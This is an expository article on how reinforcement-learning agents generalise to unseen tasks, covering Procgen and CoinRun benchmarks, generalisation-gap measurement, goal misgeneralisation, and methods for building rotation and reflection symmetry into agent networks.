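# Generalisation of reinforcement-learning agents to unseen tasks, and whether built-in symmetry helps

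## What does it mean for an agent to generalise to an unseen task?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Researchers long tested each agent in the same environment it had trained in, so a high score could reflect either a general skill or a memorised routine. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, link this practice to a common failure in which agents excel in training but do badly once the environment changes even slightly.

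One proposed remedy is to build symmetry into the agent's neural network. Many environments work the same way after a rotation, a reflection or a reordering of their parts, and an agent with this fact built in does not have to learn it from experience. Whether this helps on unseen tasks depends first on what "unseen" means, and researchers use the word in several different senses.

### A small maze

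On a three-by-three board, the agent starts at S, the goal is G, and the agent cannot enter cells marked #.

```
. . G
. # .
S # .
```

The *state* is everything that bears on the next decision, which here means the map and the agent's own cell. The *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall or off the board leaves the agent where it was. After each action the environment pays a *reward*: 1 for reaching G, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ for every step of delay:

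return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the shortest route (up, up, right, right) reaches the reward on the fourth move, so its return is 0.9³ = 0.729. Two wasted moves reduce the return to about 0.59.

A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the agent an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under the best policy. It is 0.729 at S and 0.9 in the top-left corner, which is two moves from the goal. The whole set-up is called a Markov decision process. It is "Markov" because the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

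### Training tasks and test tasks

To study generalisation, we need a collection of tasks, such as different mazes, and a way to split it into training and test tasks. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced the usual model. Its example is a website whose visitors differ in age, location and device. A fixed but hidden parameter, the *context*, determines how each visitor behaves. Kirk and colleagues adapted the idea to games and robots, where the context is the random seed, identity number or list of settings that determines a level.

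The resulting *contextual decision process* runs as follows. At the start of an episode the environment draws a context c from a distribution p(c). For mazes, c fixes the walls, the start and the goal. It then stays the same until the episode ends. The possible states and actions are common to all contexts, as Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, restates the model, while the transitions, the rewards and the starting states may vary with c. (The name has a rival use. In *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (2016) the "context" is what the agent observes at each step, which is a different thing.)

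Whether the agent can see the context matters a good deal. Biedenkapp gives a toy case with two contexts and two actions, where the right action in one context is wrong in the other. An agent that cannot tell the contexts apart cannot reliably choose the right action, however long it trains. A maze agent that knew its own cell but not the map would have the same problem, but the agent here sees the whole map.

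Generalisation then becomes a matter of two sets of contexts. The agent trains on one set and faces the other with no further learning, which is why researchers call the test *zero-shot*. Some authors, among them Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, require the two sets to have no member in common. Others test on the full range of contexts, training ones included. Write R(π, C) for the average return of policy π over the contexts in a set C. The *generalisation gap*, in Kirk and colleagues' formula, is

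gap(π) = R(π, training contexts) − R(π, test contexts).

Suppose the maze above is the only training task and the test tasks are the same maze turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. An agent that has only learned to play up, up, right, right and then keep pressing right earns 0.729 in training. It never reaches the goal in the turned mazes, so its gap is 0.729. An agent that solves all four mazes has a gap of zero.

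An agent that moves at random also has no gap between its training and test returns. Turning the board only relabels the four moves, and this agent makes each of them equally often, so it earns the same poor return (about 0.12) in every copy. Kirk and colleagues warn that an agent can have a gap of zero and still perform poorly, and that the gap can also be zero because the test tasks are easier than the training tasks. They recommend using the return on the test tasks as the main measure and the gap as a supplement.

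### Three kinds of unseen task

The easiest kind of unseen task is a new level from the same generator as the training levels. The standard example is Procgen, a suite of 16 video games built to test this kind of generalisation. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. A program makes every level from a random seed. The agent trains on a fixed set of levels (500 in the hard setting, 200 in the easy one) and then plays levels from the whole range of seeds. Similarly, a program that places walls at random can generate both training and test mazes.

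A *transformed copy* is a rotated, mirrored or otherwise rearranged training level, like the three turned mazes above. If the level generator is as likely to produce any turned version of a maze as the maze itself, these copies also count as ordinary new levels from that generator. But if it always puts the start at the bottom left, it could never produce a turned copy.

A new level will almost never be a copy of an old one, even if the generator has no preferred direction. In *Integrating Symmetry into Differentiable Planning with Steerable Convolutions*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained path planners on 10,000 random maps and noted that their test maps were unlikely to be rotations or reflections of the training maps. A 15 by 15 grid of open or blocked cells has 2²²⁵ possible layouts, a number with 68 digits. The 10,000 training maps, with all their rotations and reflections, account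 for at most 80,000 of them.

The remaining kind of unseen task comes from a changed generator, such as one that makes harder levels, puts goals in different places, or adds more objects. These tasks vary a lot in how much they differ from the training tasks. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) separates interpolation, where the test settings resemble those in training, from extrapolation, where they differ. Kirk and colleagues add a case in between, where each setting occurred in training, but not together. For example, an agent might train on sparse mazes with the goal at the top and crowded mazes with the goal at the bottom, then be tested on a crowded maze with the goal at the top.

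Many authors call all these kinds of test "out-of-distribution". Strictly, the term applies only when the test tasks come from a different distribution from the training tasks. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) defines it as requiring the two distributions to have different supports, meaning that the sets of contexts they can produce must differ. New Procgen levels do not qualify, because the same generator produces both the training and test levels.

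Training and test tasks come from the same distribution if the training tasks are a fair sample from the source of the test tasks. This is true of Procgen, so Kirk and colleagues class it as a same-distribution benchmark. A list of 200 training seeds is a different set from the full range of seeds, but every training set is a finite sample, so if that difference were enough, every held-out test in machine learning would be out-of-distribution. When training and test levels share a generator, adding training levels brings the agent steadily closer to what the test will contain. When the generator changes, adding levels may not do this, since no quantity of small mazes includes a large one.

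Researchers nonetheless use these terms loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) applies the label "out-of-distribution" to whatever subset of contexts the experimenters hold out. The report on a 2020 Procgen competition, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), reserves "true generalization" for performance across a single task distribution, as opposed to robustness under "domain shift". To interpret either term, a reader has to check how the experimenters chose their test levels.

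### Turning the maze

Here is the maze after a quarter-turn clockwise.

```
S . .
# # .
. . G
```

The shortest route is now right, right, down, down. Each move is the old one turned 90 degrees clockwise, so up has become right and right has become down.

A *group* is a set of reversible transformations that includes "do nothing" and in which doing one transformation after another always gives a member of the set. The turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form the group C4. Adding mirror images gives D4, which has eight members. The *orbit* of a maze is the set of all versions of it that the group's transformations produce. Mazouz, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recall in *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* that the size of an orbit is the number of transformations in the group divided by the number that leave the object unchanged. Only the turn by 0 degrees leaves this maze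 unchanged, so its orbit under C4 has four members. An otherwise empty board with a goal in every corner and the agent in the middle looks the same after any quarter-turn, so its orbit has only one member.

Two further terms describe how a function responds to a transformation g of its input. van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues (2020), in *MDP Homomorphic Networks*, define both:

- *Invariance*: f(gx) = f(x). The output stays the same.
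- *Equivariance*: f(gx) = g f(x). The output changes in step with the input.

The value of a state should be invariant when the maze is turned. The goal is four moves from the start in both drawings, so the start has a value of 0.729 in both. The choice of action should be equivariant, meaning that it turns with the maze. An agent with an invariant policy would choose "up" at the start of the turned maze, as it did in the original, and would never leave the start because the edge of the board blocks that move.

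This holds well beyond mazes. Wang, Walters and Platt (2022), in *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning*, call a decision process *group-invariant* if rewards and transition probabilities stay the same when g acts on states and actions together:

R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and T(gs, ga, gs′) = T(s, a, s′),

where T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. They prove that the value of the best policy is then invariant and that the best policy is equivariant. Zhao and colleagues reach the same result for path planning through value iteration, a method that computes values by repeated improvement. It starts from a guess of zero for every state, which is trivially invariant. Each round replaces the guess with

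V(s) = max over a of [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) V(s′)],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. If the old guess was invariant, the new one is too: at the turned state gs, the turned action ga earns the same reward and leads with the same probabilities to turned states, which have the same value as the originals. The bracket for ga at gs therefore equals the bracket for a at s. Invariance survives every round and so holds for the final values. It also follows that if a is the best action at s, then ga is the best action at gs.

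When actions tie for best, an optimal policy may not be equivariant. Without the wall in the bottom row, for example, going up first and going right first are equally good, so an agent can play perfectly while breaking the tie one way in the original maze and the other way in the turned one. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) therefore claims only that "at least one" optimal deterministic policy is equivariant. Even that is slightly too strong, because on the empty board with four goals, an equivariant deterministic policy would have to pick a move that a quarter-turn leaves unchanged, and no such move exists. The construction of van der Pol and colleagues avoids the problem by spreading probability evenly over equivalent actions, here a quarter to each.

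All of this requires the map to turn with the agent. If the agent moves from the bottom-left to the top-left corner while the walls and the goal stay put, the value rises from 0.729 to 0.9. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish symmetry within one maze, which few mazes have, from symmetry between mazes, which comes from the grid itself and holds for any layout. Symmetry between mazes is relevant to generalisation because the map is part of the context in a contextual decision process, so a quarter-turn changes a state of a training task into a state of another task, possibly one that the agent has never seen.

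### The claim

*SiT* (Weissenbacher, Agarwal and Kawahara, 2024) claims that built-in symmetry helps on unseen tasks. Its Symmetry-Invariant Transformer is an image-processing network whose internal comparisons between parts of the picture respect rotations or reflections of the grid. The paper's discussion of limitations reports benefits in "generalization performance due to unseen tasks", but says results "seem to be comparable to CNNs" when the training and test tasks are the same. CNNs (convolutional neural networks) are the usual choice for agents that see images, and they already have one symmetry built in, since they treat a pattern alike wherever it appears in the picture. The paper is therefore comparing more built-in symmetry with less.

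Weissenbacher and colleagues use "unseen tasks" to cover all three kinds. They tested on new Procgen levels, on rotated views of a gridworld called LavaCrossing, and on LavaCrossing boards with new goal positions. They also trained on the first two difficulty levels of LavaCrossing and tested on the first three, so that test mixed familiar and harder boards. Theory gives a direct reason to expect a gain only for the rotated views. Weissenbacher and colleagues note that the Procgen environments, apart from the game CaveFlyer, do not have strong symmetries. The other half of their claim is more tentative, because they word it with "seem" and do not say how close two scores must be to count as comparable.

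## How well do agents without a symmetry prior transfer, and how is transfer measured?

To measure how much built-in symmetry helps, we first need to know how well agents without it do on unseen tasks. Much of the evidence comes from Procgen and CoinRun, an earlier game with generated levels.

### Test scores and the number of training levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how much agents overfit. The player starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right without hitting an enemy or an obstacle. The coin is the only source of reward.

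The researchers trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one more agent with no limit on the number of levels; it saw about two million. Each agent trained for 256 million time steps, and the researchers ran the whole experiment five times. The agents learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that repeatedly makes small changes to the policy to favour actions that turned out better than expected. Some agents used a three-layer convolutional network and others used a deeper one, IMPALA-CNN. In a similar experiment on random mazes, the agent used the deeper network and a memory, but saw only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it.

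The table gives the average score on training levels, then on new levels. The scores appear to be percentages of levels solved.

| Training levels | CoinRun, simple network | CoinRun, deeper network | Random mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 / 66.8 | 99.4 / 66.6 | – |
| 1,000 | 95.7 / 72.5 | 97.7 / 84.8 | 92.1 / 68.1 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 / 78.4 | 97.7 / 95.9 | 92.9 / 77.8 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 / 87.6 | 98.0 / 97.8 | 99.2 / 87.5 |
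| 64,000 | – | – | 98.6 / 97.7 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 / 90.0 | 98.1 / 98.3 | 98.8 / 99.4 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solve almost all of them but fail about a third of new ones. Training on more levels closes the gap, but much faster for the deeper network. It does better on new levels after training on 2,000 (90.9) than the simple one does after 16,000. An architectural change unrelated to rotation or reflection can therefore improve transfer more than an eightfold increase in training levels. So a symmetric network that outperforms a weak ordinary one may do so for reasons other than symmetry.

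Cobbe and colleagues repeated this experiment on the 16 Procgen games, which include a version of CoinRun, using 100 to 100,000 training levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test scores. For the hard setting, the researchers recommend 500 training levels, near the point where test scores start to improve, to leave a large gap deliberately.

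In many of the games, the *training* score also rose once the set of levels was large enough. The earlier study had found the same in a harder variant of CoinRun with several coins. The training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels, while the test score rose from 2.2 to 15.9. The researchers attribute this to easy levels teaching skills that the agent needs on hard ones. Better generalisation between training levels can thus improve performance on those levels too.

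### Why agents overfit

One reason agents transfer poorly is that they memorise their training levels. To show how far this can go, Cobbe and colleagues trained Procgen agents on the same levels in the same order every time. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but when the researchers shuffled the levels at test time, almost nothing the agents had learned carried over.

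Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, add a less obvious reason. They imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so map-reading earns the most reward and standard training teaches the robot to do that. But if the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, it would have done better to look through the windows.

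The map shows exactly where the otters are, but the robot is uncertain how to read it. Many decision processes M are consistent with the agent's training experience D, each with probability P(M | D). At test time, the agent is in the same position as if someone had drawn one M from this distribution and not told it which. Ghosh and colleagues call this an *epistemic POMDP* (partially observable Markov decision process). They prove that a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this hidden-information problem, provided that the prior probabilities of the decision processes are right.

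The best policy for the hidden-information problem can be very different from the best policy in training. It generally needs memory, because the results of earlier actions help identify the true M. If the agent has no memory, the best policy is in general partly random.

A guessing game shows why. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and must name it, losing one point for each wrong answer until it gets the right one. Suppose it gives label i a probability pᵢ of being correct and, having no memory, guesses it with probability qᵢ each time. If i is correct, the agent needs 1/qᵢ guesses on average. Ignoring discounting, the expected number of wrong guesses is

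Σ pᵢ (1/qᵢ − 1),

which is smallest when qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. With two labels at 80% and 20%, the agent should guess the likelier one two thirds of the time, and will then make 0.8 wrong guesses on average. An agent that always guesses the likelier label never finishes in one case out of five. An agent with memory can simply switch after a mistake, which brings the average down to 0.2.

When Ghosh and colleagues ran this game with images of clothing from ten classes, a standard algorithm learned to keep repeating its first answer. Two modified agents, one that guessed at random after a mistake and one that tried the labels in order of likelihood, matched its training score and did better on new images. This fits an earlier result from CoinRun, where adding randomness to the agent's actions improved test scores more than the standard remedies for overfitting did. However, the runs with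 added randomness were also twice as long as most of the others.

The problem also appears in Procgen. With only 50 training levels of the game Maze, the test return of a PPO agent fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from. Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of the levels, penalised differences between them, and combined them so that the agent could still try any action that one of the four favoured. This avoided the decline. With the usual 200 training levels, their method also beat PPO on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth.

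A symmetry prior would remove some of this uncertainty, because it rules out any hypothesis in which a rotated maze works differently from the original, but it would not help the agent recover from its remaining mistakes. Ghosh and colleagues therefore argue that network design alone cannot fully solve the problem.

### The right skill and the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skill in a new setting but pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In ordinary CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so reaching the coin and running to the right earn the same reward on every training level. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) moved the coin to random places. Their agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

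Training on more of the usual levels does not teach an agent to look for the coin, because the coin is at the end of every one. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on 100,000 such levels and then collected a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. An agent can collect the coin without looking for it because the coin often lies on the way to the end.

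Varying the coin's position during training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to collect them anywhere. Mazes required more variety. Agents trained with cheese in or near the top-right corner kept heading for that corner unless the region where cheese could appear in training was quite large.

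*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training objective instead. Ordinary training on random levels maximises the average return, which is little affected by rare levels where the two goals require different behaviour. The alternative is to minimise the largest *regret*, the agent's shortfall from the best possible return on a level. The paper proves that approximately maximising the average can leave the agent with the wrong goal, whereas approximately minimising the largest regret cannot. In gridworld tests, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find a policy that minimised the largest regret.

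The goal an agent learns is hard to predict from its reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite in 108 maze agents, which mostly preferred objects of the same shape as their training goal. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave every object one score per agent. Each agent's preferences were consistent enough that these scores correctly predicted which object it would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents trained on two goals in turn also kept some preference for features of the first.

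Built-in symmetry would not resolve such ambiguities. If the goal in every training maze lies in the corner opposite the start, a rotation-equivariant agent could learn either "go to the goal" or "go to the opposite corner", because both rules rotate with the maze.

### Scores against chance

Compared with the baseline, the CoinRun agent's 59% no longer looks like a partial success. Keshari (2026) argues in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that every generalisation gap needs a similar comparison. Keshari proposes using the *random floor* as the reference, defined as the return of an agent that acts uniformly at random on the same levels under the same evaluation.

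Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 levels of each of eight Procgen games, using two network designs and three runs of each, and tested them on 100 new levels. Training lasted 8 million steps, about a third of the usual budget for the easy setting. A PPO policy gives a probability for every action. *Sampled* evaluation draws each action according to these probabilities, while *greedy* evaluation always takes the most probable action. The table shows average returns on new levels and the gap between returns on training and new levels under sampled evaluation.

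| Game | Random floor | Sampled | Greedy | Gap (sampled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 |
| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 |

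In Miner, the same networks score five times the floor when they sample actions and about half the floor when they act greedily. The greedy score was below the floor in all six runs. In FruitBot, the greedy policy does better than sampling, so no single correction converts between sampled and greedy scores.

The clothing game suggests that greedy play can be worse than chance because an agent that always makes the same choice in the same state can repeat a useless move until time runs out, while a random agent eventually gets unstuck. Keshari considers this plausible but did not isolate the cause. Another possible cause is that several of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing, so the movement the policy favours may not be chosen because its probability is split between equivalent actions. Adding up the probabilities of these actions before choosing did not raise the scores, which counts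 against this explanation without ruling it out.

Heist has almost the same gap as Miner, but the Heist agents may not have transferred anything. A Heist level gives a reward of either 10 or 0, so the sampled policy solved about 29% of new levels and random play about 32%. The difference is well within the noise, though the data do not show that the two are equal. When Keshari trained Heist agents for 25 million steps, with more parallel copies of the game, their return on training levels rose from 4.42 to 6.94, while their return on new levels hardly moved, from 2.88 to 3.00. The gap grew from 1.54 to 3.94 because the agents got better at the training levels.

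In the longer Heist runs, one of Keshari's two networks had a significantly smaller gap than the other, but both scored close to chance on new levels. In StarPilot, the difference between the networks' gaps came entirely from their training scores. A symmetric network could likewise have a smaller gap just because it learned the training levels less well. To interpret a gap, a reader needs the training and test returns, a random agent's return on both sets of levels, and the rule used to choose actions.

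Evaluation code often doesn't specify the rule for choosing actions. Keshari examined the published code of twelve Procgen projects, eleven of which test on new levels. All eleven sampled the actions of agents like these, but in nine the evaluation code inherited that setting without an explicit choice. Keshari does not claim that any published result is wrong, and using one rule throughout at least keeps a comparison consistent. The choice of test levels can also matter. In the longer Heist runs, whether the two networks differed significantly on new levels, in the statistical sense, depended on which random draw of levels Keshari used.

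These agents were weak, and stronger ones might score above the random floor in more games. Scores in BigFish and BossFight varied too much across runs to tell whether the agents did so there. The floor is also a low standard. Cobbe and colleagues had earlier calibrated Procgen scores with a stricter one, a policy trained without seeing the screen. Dodgeball's sampled score is clearly above the random floor but slightly below the blind policy's.

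### Drone racing and world models

Agents without a symmetry prior can transfer well if their training tasks are varied enough. Green, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, trained a drone to race through sequences of gates. A program generated the tracks by drawing a smooth closed curve in space and placing gates along it. The drone practised on 96 tracks at once, and a track was likely to be replaced with a new one when the drone's reward on it stopped changing.

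The researchers then flew the drone in simulation on 40 unseen tracks, 25 times each. It succeeded in 69.8% of attempts, and a version that steered from camera images and some motion data succeeded in 60.8%. The success rate was 2.4% for an earlier method that adapts the training tracks to the drone's progress, and 0.0% for drones trained on a single track. The paper's headline 7.4-fold improvement over the earlier method refers to a score that combines success with speed.

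On four well-known tracks, the general policy was on average 14.5% slower than policies trained separately on each track. It completed all four tracks with a real drone.

The drones trained on a single track had memorised a flight path. One crashed after passing through a gate that the researchers had added exactly on its existing path. Another turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track because its training track had started with a turn in that direction.

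All the drones that did not rely on a camera received the relative positions of the next two gates, so moving the whole course sideways would not change their inputs. This built-in insensitivity to location was not enough for the single-track drones. The variety and quality of the training tracks mattered a great deal. When Green and colleagues placed gates at random instead of along a smooth curve, the combined score fell by half. But 31 of the 40 test tracks came from the same generator as the training tracks, and the researchers have not yet tested moving gates, new obstacles or very different families of tracks.

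Agents that plan with a *world model*, a learned simulation of what will happen next, are also vulnerable because an error in reading the current image carries over into every later step of the plan. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on clean images and tested them with changed backgrounds, lighting, camera positions and other distractions. Across six simulated control tasks, the world-model agents TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 had average returns of 599 and 635, while the best agent without a world model reached 752. *VIGOR* raised TD-MPC2's average to 778 by training it to make the same predictions from lightly and heavily altered images.

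Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, looked at a simpler change. They trained two kinds of agent with world models, Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, in one room of a four-room gridworld for 100,000 steps, with six runs of each. They then froze the models and measured how well these predicted the next state in the other rooms, where the effects of turning and moving forward were the same. The measure was

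G = log₁₀(error in the new room / average error in the training room),

so G = 1 means ten times the error. It concerns predictions only, and does not show how much reward an agent would lose.

Prediction errors grew in the new rooms when the agent observed its map coordinates and direction. Predictions stayed much more accurate when it observed its direction and the distances to the nearest obstacles around it, and results with both kinds of input fell in between. Because the new rooms also had different layouts, Mesbah and Wu isolated the effect of position by moving an exact copy of the training room 26 or 39 cells along the map. The coordinate-based models became less accurate, although only the agent's coordinates had changed.

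TD-MPC learns an internal description of what it observes, which could in principle leave out the room's location. Mesbah and Wu checked this by training a simple classifier in the original room to read the agent's direction from that description. The classifier did not always work in other rooms, and it failed most badly when the model's inputs were map coordinates. Where it did work reliably, the researchers had already removed most of the irrelevant information from the inputs.

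## How is a symmetry built into an agent?

Mesbah and Wu made world models less sensitive to location by leaving map coordinates out of the input. Choosing a better input is usually not enough for rotations and reflections, because the correct action changes along with the picture. Several methods make an agent's actions rotate or reflect with the picture, and all of them assume that the environment has the same symmetry.

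### Why the best action turns with the map

The environment has to be a group-invariant decision process, so that R(gs, ga) = R(s, a) and T(gs, ga, gs′) = T(s, a, s′) for every transformation g in the group. Value iteration showed earlier that the value of the best policy is then invariant and that the best actions turn with the state. Wang and colleagues prove the matching result for Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and playing perfectly afterwards, which is what many agents learn:

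Q*(gs, ga) = Q*(s, a).

Q* solves an equation defined by the rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor, and this solution is unique if the discount factor is below 1. Rotating every state and action leaves the equation unchanged, so it also leaves Q* unchanged. A policy that divides its probability evenly among the best actions is therefore optimal and equivariant. At the start of the small maze, going up is worth 0.729 and each of the other moves is worth 0.656, because it wastes a step. After the maze is rotated a quarter-turn clockwise, going right is worth 0.729 and each of the other moves is worth 0.656.

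### Merging equivalent situations

This result grew out of attempts to shrink decision processes by treating equivalent states as one, which leaves a planner less to compute. Dean and Givan's *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (1997) merges states when each action has the same effect in all of them, ignoring differences between resulting states that are themselves merged.

*Symmetries and Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Ravindran and Barto, 2001) gives a simple case that this older method cannot handle. The goal is in the top-right corner of a square grid, and cells A and B are mirror images across the diagonal through the goal. Moving east from A is equivalent to moving north from B, since both lead one step closer to the goal. But moving east from A is not equivalent to moving east from B, so the method treats the two cells as different.

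Ravindran and Barto's solution was to let the actions change names when states merge. A *homomorphism* from a decision process to a smaller one consists of a map f from states to merged states and, for each state s, a map αₛ from actions to merged actions. With bars to mark the smaller process, it must satisfy

R̄(f(s), αₛ(a)) = R(s, a) and T̄(f(s), αₛ(a), f(s′)) = Σ T(s, a, s″),

where the sum runs over every state s″ that f merges with s′, including s′ itself. Ravindran and Barto prove that an action and its merged version have the same optimal value. They also prove that a solution to the small process gives a solution to the large one. To carry the policy back, the planner takes the probability of each merged action and divides it equally among the original actions that it stands for.

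*Symmetry in Markov Decision Processes and Its Implications* (Zinkevich and Balch, 2001) had also recently defined symmetries of decision processes. Ravindran and Barto credit Zinkevich and Balch with algorithms that exploit such symmetries, and describe their own contribution as linking symmetries to model minimisation.

A decision process that contains the small maze and its three rotated copies has 96 state–action pairs, because each maze has six open cells besides the goal and four moves in each cell. Merging the pairs that C4 rotations map to each other leaves 24, the number in a single maze. An agent that solves the merged process has solved all four mazes.

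Van der Pol and colleagues show that any policy carried back from the merged process in this way is equivariant. A neural-network agent therefore does not need to construct that process. It can use a network that can represent only equivariant policies, so that experience in one maze changes the policy in all four.

Some equivalent situations are not related by a symmetry. *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Ravindran, 2004) describes a state whose only action leads to A, B or C with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. All three then lead to the goal with the same reward. A planner can merge A, B and C, but swapping them is not a symmetry because their probabilities differ. A symmetric network would miss this simplification. Ravindran notes, however, that a quick look at a problem often reveals its symmetries, but not redundancy of this kind.

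### From ordinary convolution to group convolution

An ordinary convolutional network treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears because each layer slides the same small grid of weights, called a *filter*, across the whole picture and records how strongly each place matches it. When the picture shifts, the map of matches shifts with it, so the layer is equivariant to translation, apart from effects at the edges. It is not equivariant to rotation. For example, a filter that detects a wall above an open cell will not respond to a wall to the right of one.

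A *group convolution* applies each filter in every orientation. For C4, an image goes in and four maps come out, one each for walls above, to the right, below and to the left. If the image turns clockwise by 90 degrees, each map turns with it and the maps also change places, so that what was in the "above" map is now in the "right" map. The next layer receives four maps per filter instead of one image, and its own filters have to respect this exchange. Mondal, Nair and Siddiqi (2020), in *Group Equivariant Deep Reinforcement Learning*, state the general rule for a filter K:

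K(gx) = ρₒᵤₜ(g) K(x) ρᵢₙ(g)⁻¹.

Here x is a position within the filter, K(x) is the table of weights at that position, and ρᵢₙ(g) and ρₒᵤₜ(g) describe how g rearranges the incoming and outgoing maps. Once the designer has chosen the weights at x, the rule determines the weights at every position reached by rotating x.

Between equivariant layers, a network usually replaces negative numbers with zero. It applies this rule to every number, so the result is the same whether the maps change places before or after this step. The whole stack of layers is therefore equivariant.

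A single unconstrained layer is enough to remove the guarantee that an agent respects a symmetry. Mondal and colleagues used group convolutions in an agent for the game Snake, where the player steers a snake towards food and the best move turns or flips with the screen. Their network had about a tenth as many weights as an ordinary one. Its last layer, which converts features into a value for each move, was ordinary and could treat left and right differently. They chose this so that the network could learn whether to keep the symmetry. Turning the screen was therefore not certain to turn the move, and they retrained this layer when they rotated the screen in Pacman.

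Convolution is not essential to this approach. The Symmetry-Invariant Transformer, for example, puts its constraint in the attention layers.

### Restricting the weights

The symmetry does not have to be a rotation of an image, and the input does not have to be an image at all. Van der Pol and colleagues devised a method for any finite group whose effects on a layer's inputs and outputs are known. Suppose the layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. If Lg is the matrix that transforms the input and Kg the one that transforms the output, the layer is equivariant when

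Kg W = W Lg for every g in the group.

To obtain such a matrix from an arbitrary one, the method averages over the group:

S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ Kg⁻¹ W Lg,

where |G| is the number of transformations. The result always satisfies the condition, and a matrix that already satisfies it does not change.

CartPole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it, gives a small example. The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position, the pole's angle and the velocity of each, in the order used below (position, angle, cart velocity, pole velocity). In a mirror image all four change sign and the two pushes swap. Take a single layer that computes a score for each push, with these arbitrary starting weights:

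- left: (3, −2, 2, 0)
- right: (1, 4, 0, 2)

The mirrored version of this matrix swaps the rows and changes every sign. Averaging the two gives

- left: (1, −3, 1, −1)
- right: (−1, 3, −1, 1)

If the pole leans right by 0.1 and the other three numbers are zero, the scores are −0.3 for left and 0.3 for right, so the agent pushes right. If the pole leans left by 0.1, the scores swap and the agent pushes left. The second row of weights is always the negative of the first, so the layer has four free weights instead of eight.

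Training must not undo this. Van der Pol and colleagues therefore symmetrise a large number of random matrices and extract from them a basis, a minimal set of matrices V₁, V₂, … that can be combined to make any symmetric one. The layer's weights are then

W = c₁V₁ + c₂V₂ + …,

and training adjusts only the numbers c₁, c₂ and so on. Every possible setting gives an equivariant layer.

### Turning the input to a standard position

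Another approach leaves the main network unconstrained. A smaller function h works out how the input is turned, the agent undoes that turn, the main network p processes the result, and the agent turns the answer back. Mondal (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning using Structure and Symmetries of the World*, writes this *canonicalisation* as

f(x) = h′(x) p(h(x)⁻¹x),

where h(x) is the turn applied to the input and h′(x) is the same turn applied to the output.

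For the small maze, h could use the rule that the start belongs at the bottom left. In the quarter-turned maze the start is at the top left, so the agent turns the map back by 90 degrees. The main network then receives the original maze and outputs "up". The agent turns this move clockwise to get "right", which is correct.

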